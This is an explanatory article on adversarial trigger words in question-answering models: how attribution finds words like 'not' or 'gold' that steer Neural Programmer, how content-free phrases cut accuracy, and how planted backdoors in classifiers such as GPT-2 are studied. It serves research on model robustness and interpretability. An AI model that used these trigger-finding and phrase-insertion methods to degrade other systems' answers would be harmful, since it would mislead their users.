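# Adversarial attacks on question-answering models through learned trigger words, and why they carry over between architectures

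## Question-answering models and the ways they can be misled

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language, usually with a source of information, and returns an answer. Most systems of the past decade are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters that training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A network can fit its examples and score well on new test questions while depending on only a few words of each question or on the layout of the source. Anyone who knows which words or cues matter can then make the model answer wrongly without changing what the question asks. A trigger word is a word that pushes a model towards a certain operation or answer whether or not the question's meaning calls for it.

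### Tables, passages and images

The source may be a table. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) gives the example of a list of Summer Olympics with columns for the year, city, country and number of participating nations. To answer "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?", a system has to find the two rows for Greece, 1896 and 2004, and return the later year.

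Question-answering models are often given a passage of text and have to mark the words that answer a question about it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected more than 100,000 such questions about Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a stretch of the passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, use a passage which mentions that John Elway was 38 when the Broncos won Super Bowl XXXIII. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the system has to pick out "John Elway".

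*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) examines a network that answers questions about images. The network can only pick from the 3,000 answers that were most frequent in its training data. For example, given a photograph of a building and the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", it answers "very".

In each case, the possible answers are fairly limited before the model reads the question (a cell or a simple calculation, a stretch of text, an entry on a list). This is probably part of why a model can answer so many questions correctly from only a fragment of each.

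### How Neural Programmer answers from a table

Early work on trigger words used Neural Programmer as its main model for answering questions about tables. *Neural Programmer* (2015) introduced the design on synthetic tables, where it reached more than 99% accuracy on most types of question. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016) then adapted it to real tables from Wikipedia.

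The model turns each question into a program of four steps, each of which pairs one operator with one column of the table. One part of the network processes the question word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers. A selector uses these numbers and a running record of the steps so far to compute two sets of probabilities, one over the 15 built-in operators and one over the columns.

The operators act on a selection of rows, which starts as the whole table. "Select" keeps the rows with a cell that matches a phrase in the question. "First", "last", "previous" and "next" pick rows by position or shift the selection up or down. There are operators for the largest value, the smallest value and the most frequent entry in a column, and four for comparisons such as "greater than". "Reset" restores the full table. At the end, "count" returns the number of rows still in the selection, or "print"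 returns their entries in the chosen column.

Mudrakarta and colleagues give the example program "reset (score), reset (score), min (score), print (name)", which returns the name of the person with the lowest score. On a made-up table where Ana has 71, Ben has 68 and Cy has 74, it returns Ben.

| Step | Operator (column) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reset (score) | Ana, Ben and Cy in the selection |
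| 2 | reset (score) | no change |
| 3 | min (score) | only Ben in the selection |
| 4 | print (name) | answer: "Ben" |

The two resets are padding, because the model always runs four steps and this task needs only two. The column attached to a reset has no effect. In the "min" step, each row starts with a weight of 1, and the operator subtracts the weights of all selected rows with a lower score, stopping at zero. Ana has one lower-scoring row and ends at 0, Ben has none and stays at 1, and Cy has two and also ends at 0.

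The model needs weights for training, when it computes the result of every operator and blends the results in proportion to the operators' probabilities. This lets the training procedure calculate the gradient, the rate at which the answer changes with each parameter. Many attacks also use the gradient. After training, the model stops blending and takes the most probable operator and column at each step. A word that changes even one of these choices therefore makes the model run a different program, which often gives a different answer.

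### Learning from answers alone

The real tables came from WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Pasupat and Liang chose random tables with at least eight rows and five columns and paid online workers to write trivia questions about them, using prompts that pushed the workers towards harder wording. Other workers then answered the questions, and the dataset kept only those where at least two workers agreed on the answer, about 69% of the total. A fifth of the tables were set aside for the test set, so its questions may involve column names that don't appear in the training data.

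Each example consists of a question, a table and an answer. Nobody wrote down the steps that lead to the answer, which would have taken experts and a good deal of money. Neural Programmer has to find its programs from the final answers alone. Neelakantan and colleagues reached 34.2% accuracy on the test set in this way, against 37.1% for Pasupat and Liang's more traditional system. (The copy that Mudrakarta and colleagues trained for their attacks scored 33.5% on the validation set.)

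The trouble is that many programs reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, call these programs spurious and illustrate them with an athlete's results:

| Year | Venue | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hungary | 2nd | 47.12 |
| 2003 | Finland | 1st | 46.69 |
| 2005 | Germany | 11th | 46.62 |
| 2007 | Thailand | 1st | 182.05 |
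| 2008 | China | 7th | 180.32 |

The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and the answer is Thailand. A correct program keeps the first-place rows, takes the last of them and returns the venue. But a program that takes the first-place row with the longest time also returns Thailand. So does one that subtracts 1 from the year in the bottom row and looks up the venue for 2007. Training that checks only the answer rewards all three programs equally.

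Such coincidences are common. For an average training question, Pasupat and Liang found about 25,000 programs that produce the right answer. Many are harmless variants of the correct program, and the count comes from a richer programming language than Neural Programmer's four steps, so it does not carry over directly. It still gives an idea of how many programs can fit a single right answer. Changing the table exposes the spurious ones. In one altered version of the athlete's results, the correct program returns China, while the longest-time program returns Germany. With human answers on a handful of altered tables per question, Pasupat and Liang could rule out 92.1% of the spurious programs.

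Neural Programmer had no such check in its training, and Neelakantan and colleagues acknowledge that some of its programs give the right answer only on certain tables. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that for "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the model ran "reset, prev, first, print". With the whole table selected, "prev" drops the bottom row and "first" then takes the top one. The program never compares medal counts. It succeeds only because the table lists nations in order of their gold medals, and reordering the rows would make it fail. Attribution, which scores each input word's contribution to the output, traced the choice of "first" to the word "gold".

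### Reading the table as text

Language models, which produce text one piece at a time and have no list of operators, have since largely replaced designs of this kind. According to the survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), the usual method is to write the table out as text, most often in Markdown, a simple notation that separates cells with vertical bars. The model receives this text along with the question and writes an answer.

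As early as 2016, Neelakantan and colleagues tried a baseline network that received the table and question as one sequence. It reached only 8.9% accuracy, even though they left out the longest inputs. Language models are first trained on enormous amounts of other text. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them, with up to about 32 billion parameters, on samples that included 500 questions from WikiTableQuestions. Without writing out any reasoning first, Llama-3.1-8B answered 50.2% correctly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 64.6%.

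One of their examples is almost the same question that misled Neural Programmer. The table lists figure-skating medals at the Asian Winter Games, and the question is "which nation won the most gold medals?" The models correctly answer "China", which is also in the top row. Taking the first row would therefore have given the right answer, while searching for the largest number in the gold column would have returned "Total", because the bottom row adds up all the medals. We cannot tell from the right answer how a model reached it, and with a language model there is no program to inspect.

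Attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input feeds into the next stage of processing, offers indirect and at best partial evidence of how a model finds an answer. Wang and colleagues found that attention in the middle layers of the network concentrated on the "China" cell and the "Gold" column header, which is consistent with a real lookup. But on 200 simple lookup questions, the cells with the most attention in those layers matched the final response only 53.0% of the time for a Llama model and 43.9% for a Qwen model.

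The same table can also be written as text in many different ways, a source of variation that Neural Programmer did not have. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the choice between Markdown and HTML, the markup language of web pages, usually changed accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Other formats matter more. *LTEM* (2026), which proposes an extended form of Markdown, compared six formats on five models, using the same questions and table contents throughout. Four of the five models did significantly better with the new format than with LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the share of invalid responses was 0.14% with the new format, compared with 2.67% with LaTeX.

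### What counts as an attack

An adversarial input is an altered version of an ordinary input that makes a model give a wrong answer, or the particular answer an attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, that the altered input should be similar to the original. This is easy with images, because people don't notice tiny changes to the pixels. In text, however, changing a single word can change the right answer, as when "fewest" replaces "most". Jia and Liang therefore require that an attack be valid, meaning that a person would still accept the recorded answer as correct for the altered input. Otherwise, accuracy might fall only because the correct answer had changed.

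Models can fail in two opposite ways. One is overstability, where a model keeps the same answer even though the meaning of the input has changed. Jia and Liang illustrate it with a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and another about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881, which an overstable model treats as interchangeable. Similarly, when Mudrakarta and colleagues asked the image network described earlier how *spherical* the white bricks were, it still answered "very". The other is oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer although the meaning is the same, for instance after someone adds "in not a lot of words" to a question.

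The same question-answering model can easily keep its answer when a change to the text should alter it, and change its answer when it shouldn't. Both faults can have the same cause: the output depends on only a handful of words. Changing any other word then has no effect, while inserting one of the handful can change the answer.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs to know. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. For attacks on question-answering models, access to the model's internals and gradients matters most. An attacker can use these to calculate which words to change. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Among Jia and Liang's black-box attacks, one doesn't use the model at all, another needs only its answers, and a third needs the probability the model gives each possible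 answer.

A black-box attacker can also build the attack on a source model that is open to inspection, then try it on a target model that is not. The attack transfers if it succeeds on the target. In experiments, transfer rates between models of different designs vary a great deal with the type of attack.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Someone who can influence a model's training can also create a trigger deliberately. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes backdoor attacks, in which the attacker typically adds altered examples to the training data so that a chosen pattern, such as a specific phrase in text, later produces an output the attacker has chosen. Without the pattern, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training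 data and the inputs at test time.

The link between "gold" and "first" in Neural Programmer arose during training without anyone planting it, most likely because the training tables often listed the winner at the top, so a program that took the top row was often right. An attacker can exploit such a link without access to the training process, but needs a way to find it.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that "natural backdoors" are widespread in models trained on clean data, much as software contains security holes that no programmer intended. A fixed change to the input would set off a natural backdoor just as it would a planted one, so someone who sees only the model's answers may be unable to tell which kind they have found. The difference matters more to whoever has to repair the model, because removing doctored examples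 from the training data can help against a planted trigger but not against one the model learned from accurate tables and genuine questions.

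## Finding the words a model relies on

Someone with access to a model's internals can look for trigger words by calculating attributions. Mudrakarta and colleagues did this with Integrated Gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). Sundararajan and Taly were also among Mudrakarta's co-authors.

### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

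A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so we can calculate how fast the output would change if any of these numbers changed slightly. This rate is the gradient with respect to the input. The simplest kind of attribution multiplies each number by its gradient.

The gradient is a poor measure of an input's importance when the output has levelled off. For example, the output of a toy network with a single input, F(x) = min(1, 2x), climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At x = 1 the gradient is 0, so using it as the measure gives the input no importance. But the output would have been 0 if x were 0, so the input did matter. The same thing happens in real networks whenever they assign an answer a probability close to 1.

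Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by looking at the whole way from "no input" to the actual input:

1. Choose a baseline, an input that carries no information. In the toy case this is x = 0.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, here from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate the gradient at every point on the way and take the average. It is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average is 1.
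4. Multiply the average by the distance from the baseline to the input. Here that gives 1 × 1 = 1.

The input now gets full credit. In general, for input x and baseline x′, the attribution of the i-th number is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Adding up the results for all the numbers in a word's embedding gives the attribution of the word.

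The attributions of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. A computer can evaluate the gradient at only a limited number of points, so the computed total is approximate, and comparing it with F(x) − F(x′) shows the error. With five evenly spaced points (0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), the toy case gives 0.8 instead of 1, and with 25 points it gives 0.96. For real networks, between 20 and 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value.

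Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the entire path. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but they admit that preferring one answer to the other in this example is somewhat subjective. The same ambiguity arises when dividing credit between two words that only have an effect together.

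Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question, made of the model's padding embeddings, as the baseline. They left the image, table or passage in place, so the attributions show how the question changed the output from what the model would have produced with the source alone. The researchers left out examples where the image network gave the same answer to the empty question as to the real one, because there was no change of answer to explain. The attributions therefore miss the cases where the network depends least on the question.

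### Why Neural Programmer took the top row

Neural Programmer took the top row to answer "which nation earned the most gold medals?" because it chose the operator "first". Its choices depend on more than the words. Before the network runs, the program compares the question with the table, adds marker symbols to the question where it finds matches, and calculates "priors", extra numbers that favour matching columns. The baseline sets these priors to zero. These are the attributions for the choice of "first":

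| Input | Attribution |
|---|---|
| which | −0.21 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| the | −0.09 |
| most | −0.62 |
| **gold** | **0.98** |
| medals | −0.23 |
| marker for a column match | −0.10 |
| prior from table matches | 0.00 |
| prior from column matches | 1.96 |
| **Total** | **0.99** |

The attributions total 0.99, so by completeness the probability of "first" rose from close to 0 with the empty question to close to 1 with the real one. A single attribution can be larger than 1 because others are negative. Only "gold" pushed the model towards "first", while "most", which does call for a comparison, pushed against it.

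However, the column prior contributed twice as much as "gold". "Gold" and "nation" are both column names in this table, so the word "gold" probably contributed through both its embedding and the prior. Attributing the error to the word alone would be too simple.

With an empty question, the model would have applied "max" to the "total" column at this step and then printed the nation. That program finds the country with the most medals overall, which is closer to answering the question than taking the top row. In this case, the words of the question led the model to choose a row by position instead of comparing medal counts.

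### Trigger words for each operator

Mudrakarta and colleagues list the triggers of 12 of the model's 15 operators. The table below gives seven of them, without the marker symbols.

| Operator | Trigger words |
|---|---|
| next | after, not, many, next, same, how, below |
| prev | before, many, than, previous, above, how, at, most |
| first | first, before, after, who, previous, or, peak |
| last | last, or, after, next, the, chart, not |
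| min | least, the, not |
| max | most, largest |
| count | many, how, number, total, of, difference, between, long, times |

Many of these triggers are reasonable. A question with "least" in it often needs the smallest value, and "below" is a good reason to move down a row. But "not" triggers "next", "last" and "min", and "same" triggers "next", though neither word implies the operators it triggers. "Many" triggers six of the 12 operators, including "prev", perhaps because "how many" is such a common way to begin a question that the word appeared with many kinds of programs in training.

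"Gold" is missing from the list for "first". It may only affect questions about medal tables, or questions where it also matches a column name. An attacker who wants a phrase that works on many questions would do better with a word like "not", which affects several operators and fits easily into a phrase that contains no request.

Triggers like these also occur outside Neural Programmer. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a different kind of network on WikiTableQuestions to predict the type of answer a question calls for, such as a number or a date. Attributions showed that the network sensibly used "how many" and "total number" as signs of a number, but it also used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

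### Deleting all the other words

If a model relies on only a few words, it should still do fairly well when the others are gone. Mudrakarta and colleagues used this idea in an overstability test. They counted how often each word had the highest attribution in a question and ranked the words by this count. Then they deleted all but the top-ranked words from every validation question and measured accuracy again, repeating this with longer and longer lists of words to keep. In an example from their presentation of the work, "How many players scored more than 10 goals?" becomes "How many".

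When "color" was the only word left in the questions, the image network kept more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1%, but most of that accuracy came from the image alone. With empty questions, the network still answered about 27% correctly, which is 44.3% of its original accuracy. Keeping "color" raised this to a little over 30%. The whole gain must have come from questions that contain the word, since all the others were empty.

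The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the network uses such words to determine the type of answer, then picks from the few answers of that type that suit the image. This would explain why it does so well with fragments and why it answered "very" no matter how they changed the question about the bricks.

Neural Programmer kept over half of its accuracy with five items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and the marker for a match with the table. But it also still had its column priors, which come from comparing the question with the table. These may well have preserved some information about the deleted words, such as which column the question mentioned, so the result is weaker evidence of overstability than it first appears.

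If a model gives the right number for "How many" alone, the words "players" and "10" can't have helped it, but tests of this kind can't show whether the model uses those words when they are there. To find out, one has to change them within a complete question and see whether the answer changes.

### Programs chosen without a question

With an empty question, Neural Programmer still produces a program, which can only depend on the table. Mudrakarta and colleagues call it the table-specific default program. They then used Integrated Gradients again, this time to find the column names that had the most influence on it. These were the five most common default programs ("mfe" selects the most frequent entry):

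| Default program | Number of tables | Some of the most influential column names |
|---|---|---|
| reset, reset, max, print | 109 | date, position, points |
| reset, prev, max, print | 68 | rank, total, bronze, gold |
| reset, reset, first, print | 29 | name, notes, year, nationality |
| reset, mfe, first, print | 25 | notes, date, title, role |
| reset, reset, min, print | 17 | year, height, name, floors |

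The top two cover 177 of the 320 tables in the full list. The second is the default for medal tables, which often end with a row of totals, so it helps to drop the bottom row with "prev". But the column names trigger "prev", and they are the same whether or not the table has a row of totals, so the model drops a real country when that row is missing.

When the model did receive a question, an average of 36.9% of its operators matched those in the default program. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on the table. But some of the overlap is harmless, because all the default programs begin with "reset" and nearly all end with "print", as do many correct programs. The figure would mean more if it covered only the two middle steps, which determine whether the program compares values or goes by position.

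### Do attributions describe what the model does?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. An unfaithful attribution can still look convincing, and several groups have tried to find out how often this happens.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) focused on the words with the lowest attribution scores, whereas most work on attribution focuses on those with the highest. In a method they called input reduction, they repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring word from a question and recalculated the scores, for as long as the model gave the same answer. If the scores are a good guide to importance, the words that matter should be the last ones left.

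The words a model relies on are often not the ones a person would need to answer the question. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", a reading model gave the same correct answer when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another passage said where each of the two Super Bowl teams had practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, the question could mean either team, so it can't be answered. The model still gave the right answer with about 90% confidence, even when the question was reduced to "Where did practice Super?"

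On average, Feng and colleagues could cut questions about passages to 2.27 words and questions about images to 2.30. Their image model had the same design as the one Mudrakarta and colleagues tested. With the shortened questions, people's score on passages, which measures overlap with the recorded answer, fell from 80.58 to 31.72, and their accuracy on images fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. That accuracy is still high for questions like "flower?". People can also guess from an image and a fragment, so a right answer to a fragment is not always a sign of a fault in the model.

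These results support the claim that models can answer using very little of the question. They are less encouraging for attributions, because a word's importance depended heavily on which other words were present. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important when just one other word was removed. A ranking calculated on complete questions may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in the overstability test, where most of the words are gone.

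But Feng and colleagues used plain gradients and the effect of removing one word at a time, not Integrated Gradients. They also attributed much of the problem to the models themselves. A low score for "Broncos" was accurate, since the model made little use of the word. They thought the underlying problem was that models never learn to be uncertain about meaningless input. When they trained the reading model further to be uncertain about shortened questions, the average length to which a question could be cut rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can understand.

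*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports a similar result for language models given prompts that contain worked examples. On average, 65.3% of the characters in these prompts could be deleted without changing the content of the output. Worked examples contain a lot of repetition, so this is not evidence that the models ignore the questions they are asked.

### Testing attributions on planted triggers

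It is hard to tell whether an attribution is right when nobody knows which words the model relies on. To solve this problem, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted made-up tokens (words or pieces of words) into some of the training texts for text classifiers and set the label according to the token. The trained models were almost 100% accurate on new texts where only the token indicated the label, while models without this training did no better than chance. The planted token therefore had to be the most important one, and a good attribution method should rank it first.

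They tried this on an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, and on BERT, which uses the transformer design behind today's language models. The table shows how often each of three methods ranked a single planted token first in film reviews. The method in the first row is the closest to that of Mudrakarta and colleagues.

| Method | LSTM, short texts | LSTM, long texts | BERT, short texts | BERT, long texts |
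|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on probabilities, padding as baseline | 95% | 83% | 81% | 21% |
| Integrated Gradients on raw scores, "unknown word" (LSTM) or mask (BERT) as baseline | 100% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Size of the plain gradient | 95% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

For the LSTM, Integrated Gradients worked well with either baseline. This gives more confidence in the 2018 results, because the image network read its questions with an LSTM and Neural Programmer also read them word by word. For BERT, the result depended on details that many users would overlook. The plain gradient, which fails on the toy example, was the most reliable method.

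Integrated Gradients did worse when the label depended on two tokens. When the order of the two tokens determined the label, the version that used padding as its baseline found only 10% of the planted tokens in BERT's short texts and 14% in the long ones. Question-answering models probably learn many links of this more complicated kind, as with "gold" when the table has a "gold" column.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as more natural triggers. They trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews, and made one actor's name appear only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the name associated with the opposite sentiment into test reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. At 1%, the model misclassified every such review.

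Eshuijs and colleagues then found that a few attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, reacted strongly to the names and pushed the model towards a label. To check this, they ran the model on reviews with a random name but copied in the internal signals that the negative actor's name had produced along this route. The copied signals reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. This is stronger evidence than a high attribution because it shows that the signals change the output, but a good part of the effect came through other routes.

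### Predicting what happens when the facts change

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, asked whether attributions can predict how a model will react to a change. In one example, the question was whether two films are both documentaries. The model correctly answered "yes", and Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the descriptions of both films. The model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues changed one or both of the films to a romance, even though the scores had made it look as if the model had compared the two.

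They repeated this with 50 yes/no questions and tried to predict from the attributions alone whether the model would ever change its answer. Predictions based on Integrated Gradients were right for 72% of the questions, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. They also tried to predict which questions would withstand the misleading sentences that Jia and Liang add to passages, and were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for guessing. These are best-case figures, because they chose the cut-off between a "high" and a "low" score that gave the most correct predictions on the same examples.

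Their own method, which scores pairs of words instead of single words, reached 84% on the yes/no questions and 70.0% on the misleading sentences. Its advantage on the yes/no questions makes sense, since answering a question from a passage means matching words in the question with words in the passage. Scores for single words can show that "documentary" mattered, but not whether the model compared it with anything.

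### Attribution in today's language models

The recent evidence on Integrated Gradients is mixed. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about passages. They measured the probability of the correct answer after blanking out the passage words with the highest attributions, and again after keeping only those words. The method's score is the difference between the two results, and higher is better.

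| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −3.27 |
| Random order | 1.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.61 |
| Average attention | 72.40 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 74.78 |

Integrated Gradients did far better than the plain gradient here, the reverse of the result for BERT. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), however, concludes that Integrated Gradients "performs poorly for LLMs". Nearly all the attribution went to the first few tokens of the text, which language models tend to attend to heavily whatever those tokens are. The two findings may be compatible, since Jantsch and colleagues only blanked out words within the passage, so high scores for the opening words of the prompt would not have counted against the method. An attacker looking for trigger words in a question would have to deal with those scores.

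Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the words that attribution methods picked out with random sets of the same size. They tested attention and plain gradients on seven language models. In 18 of 56 English settings, the chosen words preserved the model's prediction less well than random words did when everything else was deleted. The results also depended heavily on how the other words were removed. For one Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the words with the most attention beat random words 86.4% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time when words from other texts replaced them.

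Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another flaw. Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and looks better than it is. When they made all the methods keep the same expected number of words, none was consistently best at finding words sufficient for the output.

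*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for a faithful attribution. It has to predict the effect of changing the input, and the changed input has to be of a kind the model was trained on. Gradients fail the first because they describe tiny changes, while people replace whole words. Methods that blank out words fail the second. Integrated Gradients seems to have both problems, since it relies on gradients at points partway between padding and real words, which correspond to no text. One remedy is to train the model on text with gaps from the start.

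The words a model relies on are harder to identify when it writes out its reasoning, because a word in the question can also influence the answer through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces attributions back through this text as well. On two question-answering datasets, this improved faithfulness in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11%. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%.

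### Can perturbations confirm the attributions?

Mudrakarta and colleagues defend their attributions with tests in which they changed the questions. Changing words with low attributions usually left the answer the same. Adding harmless phrases built from trigger words lowered accuracy much more than adding similar phrases built from words with low attributions. The second result is more convincing because both sets of phrases make a question longer and slightly odd, so oddness alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

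Yet a year earlier, Sundararajan and colleagues had been sceptical of this sort of evidence. When a changed input gives a surprising result, they argued, the cause could be a bad attribution, a flaw in the model or the strangeness of the new input, and they could think of no test that would separate the three. They therefore relied on mathematical properties such as completeness. But completeness only guarantees that the scores add up correctly, and an attribution can satisfy it and still mislead, as in the example of the two documentaries.

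None of this matters much to an attacker, because a list of likely triggers is useful even if some are wrong. It takes little effort to try each one on the model and keep those that work. Explaining a particular answer requires stronger evidence. The 0.98 for "gold" is good reason to suspect that the word made Neural Programmer choose "first", but the direct test would be to replace "gold" with "silver", on a table that also has a "silver" column, and see whether the model still selects the top row.

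## Changing the question: harmless phrases and dropped words

The easiest way for an attacker to use a trigger word is to add it to a question that doesn't need it. Mudrakarta and colleagues did this with content-free phrases, which don't change the question's meaning. They also deleted unnecessary small words, and replaced the subjects of questions to see whether the answers would change as they should.

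### From trigger words to phrases

The attacks on Neural Programmer use everyday phrases built around words that trigger its operators for no good reason. "In not a lot of words" contains "not", which triggers three operators. "If its all the same" contains "same", which triggers both the "next" operator and the one that picks the most frequent entry. "In not many words" contains both "not" and "many", and "one way or another" contains "or".

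A person would answer "in not a lot of words, which nation earned the most gold medals?" exactly as before. Neural Programmer often didn't. Its accuracy was 33.5% on the original questions, and this is what remained with each phrase:

| Phrase | After the question | Before the question |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| in not many words | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| if its all the same | 18.7% | 21.8% |
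| one way or another | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| do you know (control) | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| please answer (control) | 30.7% | 32.3% |

The two control phrases, made up of words with low attributions, did little harm. Every phrase did more damage at the end of the question than at the start. Neural Programmer condenses the question word by word, so the last words may have more influence on the result, but nobody tested this explanation.

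The image network has no operators, so Mudrakarta and colleagues built its phrases from the generic words that most often had high attributions. They placed each phrase before the question. The network's original accuracy was 61.1%.

| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| what is the answer to | 31.7% |
| in not many words | 32.5% |
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% |
| answer this for me (control) | 49.8% |
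| tell me (control) | 51.3% |
| answer this (control) | 55.7% |

This network scored about 27% with no question, so the phrase "what is the answer to" removed more than four fifths of the accuracy that the questions had added.

The failures of both models are cases of oversensitivity.

### Counting several attempts

The best-known results of this work are accuracies of 3.3% for Neural Programmer and 19% for the image network. Both are lower than any figure in the tables because they are union accuracies, which count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every attack. This is a sensible measure of what an attacker can do with several tries, since one success is enough.

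Each extra attempt usually lowers union accuracy and can never raise it. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly, and each of two phrases makes it miss two of them. The model still gets eight right with either phrase, but if the phrases affect different questions, it gets only six right in both cases. Even harmless changes tend to cause a few errors each, so enough of them would make almost any model look bad. Union accuracy therefore means little without a control given the same number of tries.

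For the image network, the comparison is even. Three attack phrases left 19%, and three control phrases in the same position left 46.9%.

For Neural Programmer, the attack's 3.3% accuracy is not fairly comparable with the control's 27.1%, because the attack used four phrases in two positions and the control used only two phrases. A fairer figure is the 5.6% accuracy that remained after two of the attack phrases, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same".

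The 5.6% and the 27.1% may not cover the same positions. Mudrakarta and colleagues don't say which positions either figure covers, and they label the control result a union of "prefixes" even though they also tested suffixes. The arithmetic suggests that both figures include suffixes. As prefixes, the two controls lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 2.3 percentage points, so together they should have left at least 30.0%, which is more than 27.1%. The same calculation for the two attack phrases gives at least 8.9%, which is more than 5.6%. But these calculations leave out cases where a phrase turns a wrong answer into a right one.

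The weakest single attack, putting "one way or another" at the start of the question, reduced accuracy to 23.5%. That is already below the union accuracy of the controls, so the number of tries can't explain the difference.

Length might explain some of the difference between the control and attack phrases, since the controls for Neural Programmer have two or three words and the attack phrases have four to six. On the image network, two four-word phrases allow a closer comparison. Accuracy fell to 32.5% with the attack phrase "in not many words" and to 49.8% with the control "answer this for me". The choice of words clearly mattered there, but even the control lowered accuracy by 11 points.

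*Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts failures in a similar way for language models. It tests factual questions with paraphrases and reports the number of failures under a single paraphrase separately from the number of questions that fail under at least one of five.

### Deleting small words

People often leave out small words when they type a search, so they might write "top ethnicity" instead of "what ethnicity is at the top?" Neural Programmer answered the full question correctly, and the word "at" made it choose the operator "next". Without "at", the model chose a different operator and gave a wrong answer.

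Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted 56 such stop words, including "the", "is", "of" and "show", from the questions. Neural Programmer's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5% and the image network's from 61.1% to 52.0%, a relative drop of about 15% in each case. "At" is not on their list, so these drops don't include cases like the one above. They tested Neural Programmer only on questions it had originally answered correctly, so the deletions could lower its accuracy but not raise it.

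This is also oversensitivity if the shortened questions keep their meaning. The researchers avoided standard lists of stop words because these contain words like "after", which is essential in "who ranked right after turkey?" But their own list includes "from", "to" and "only". Without "from" and "to", "flights from Oslo to Rome" no longer shows which city the flights leave from. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from questions that had become ambiguous.

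The same problem affects tests of current language models. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) deleted whole classes of words from the questions they gave to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest version removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and verbs such as "would". Accuracy fell, and three of the four commercial models wrote longer answers. GPT-5.4 received an average of 15.3 fewer tokens per question and produced 18.0 more. But prepositions include "before" and "after", so the deletions sometimes removed information from the question, and a wrong answer did not always indicate oversensitivity.

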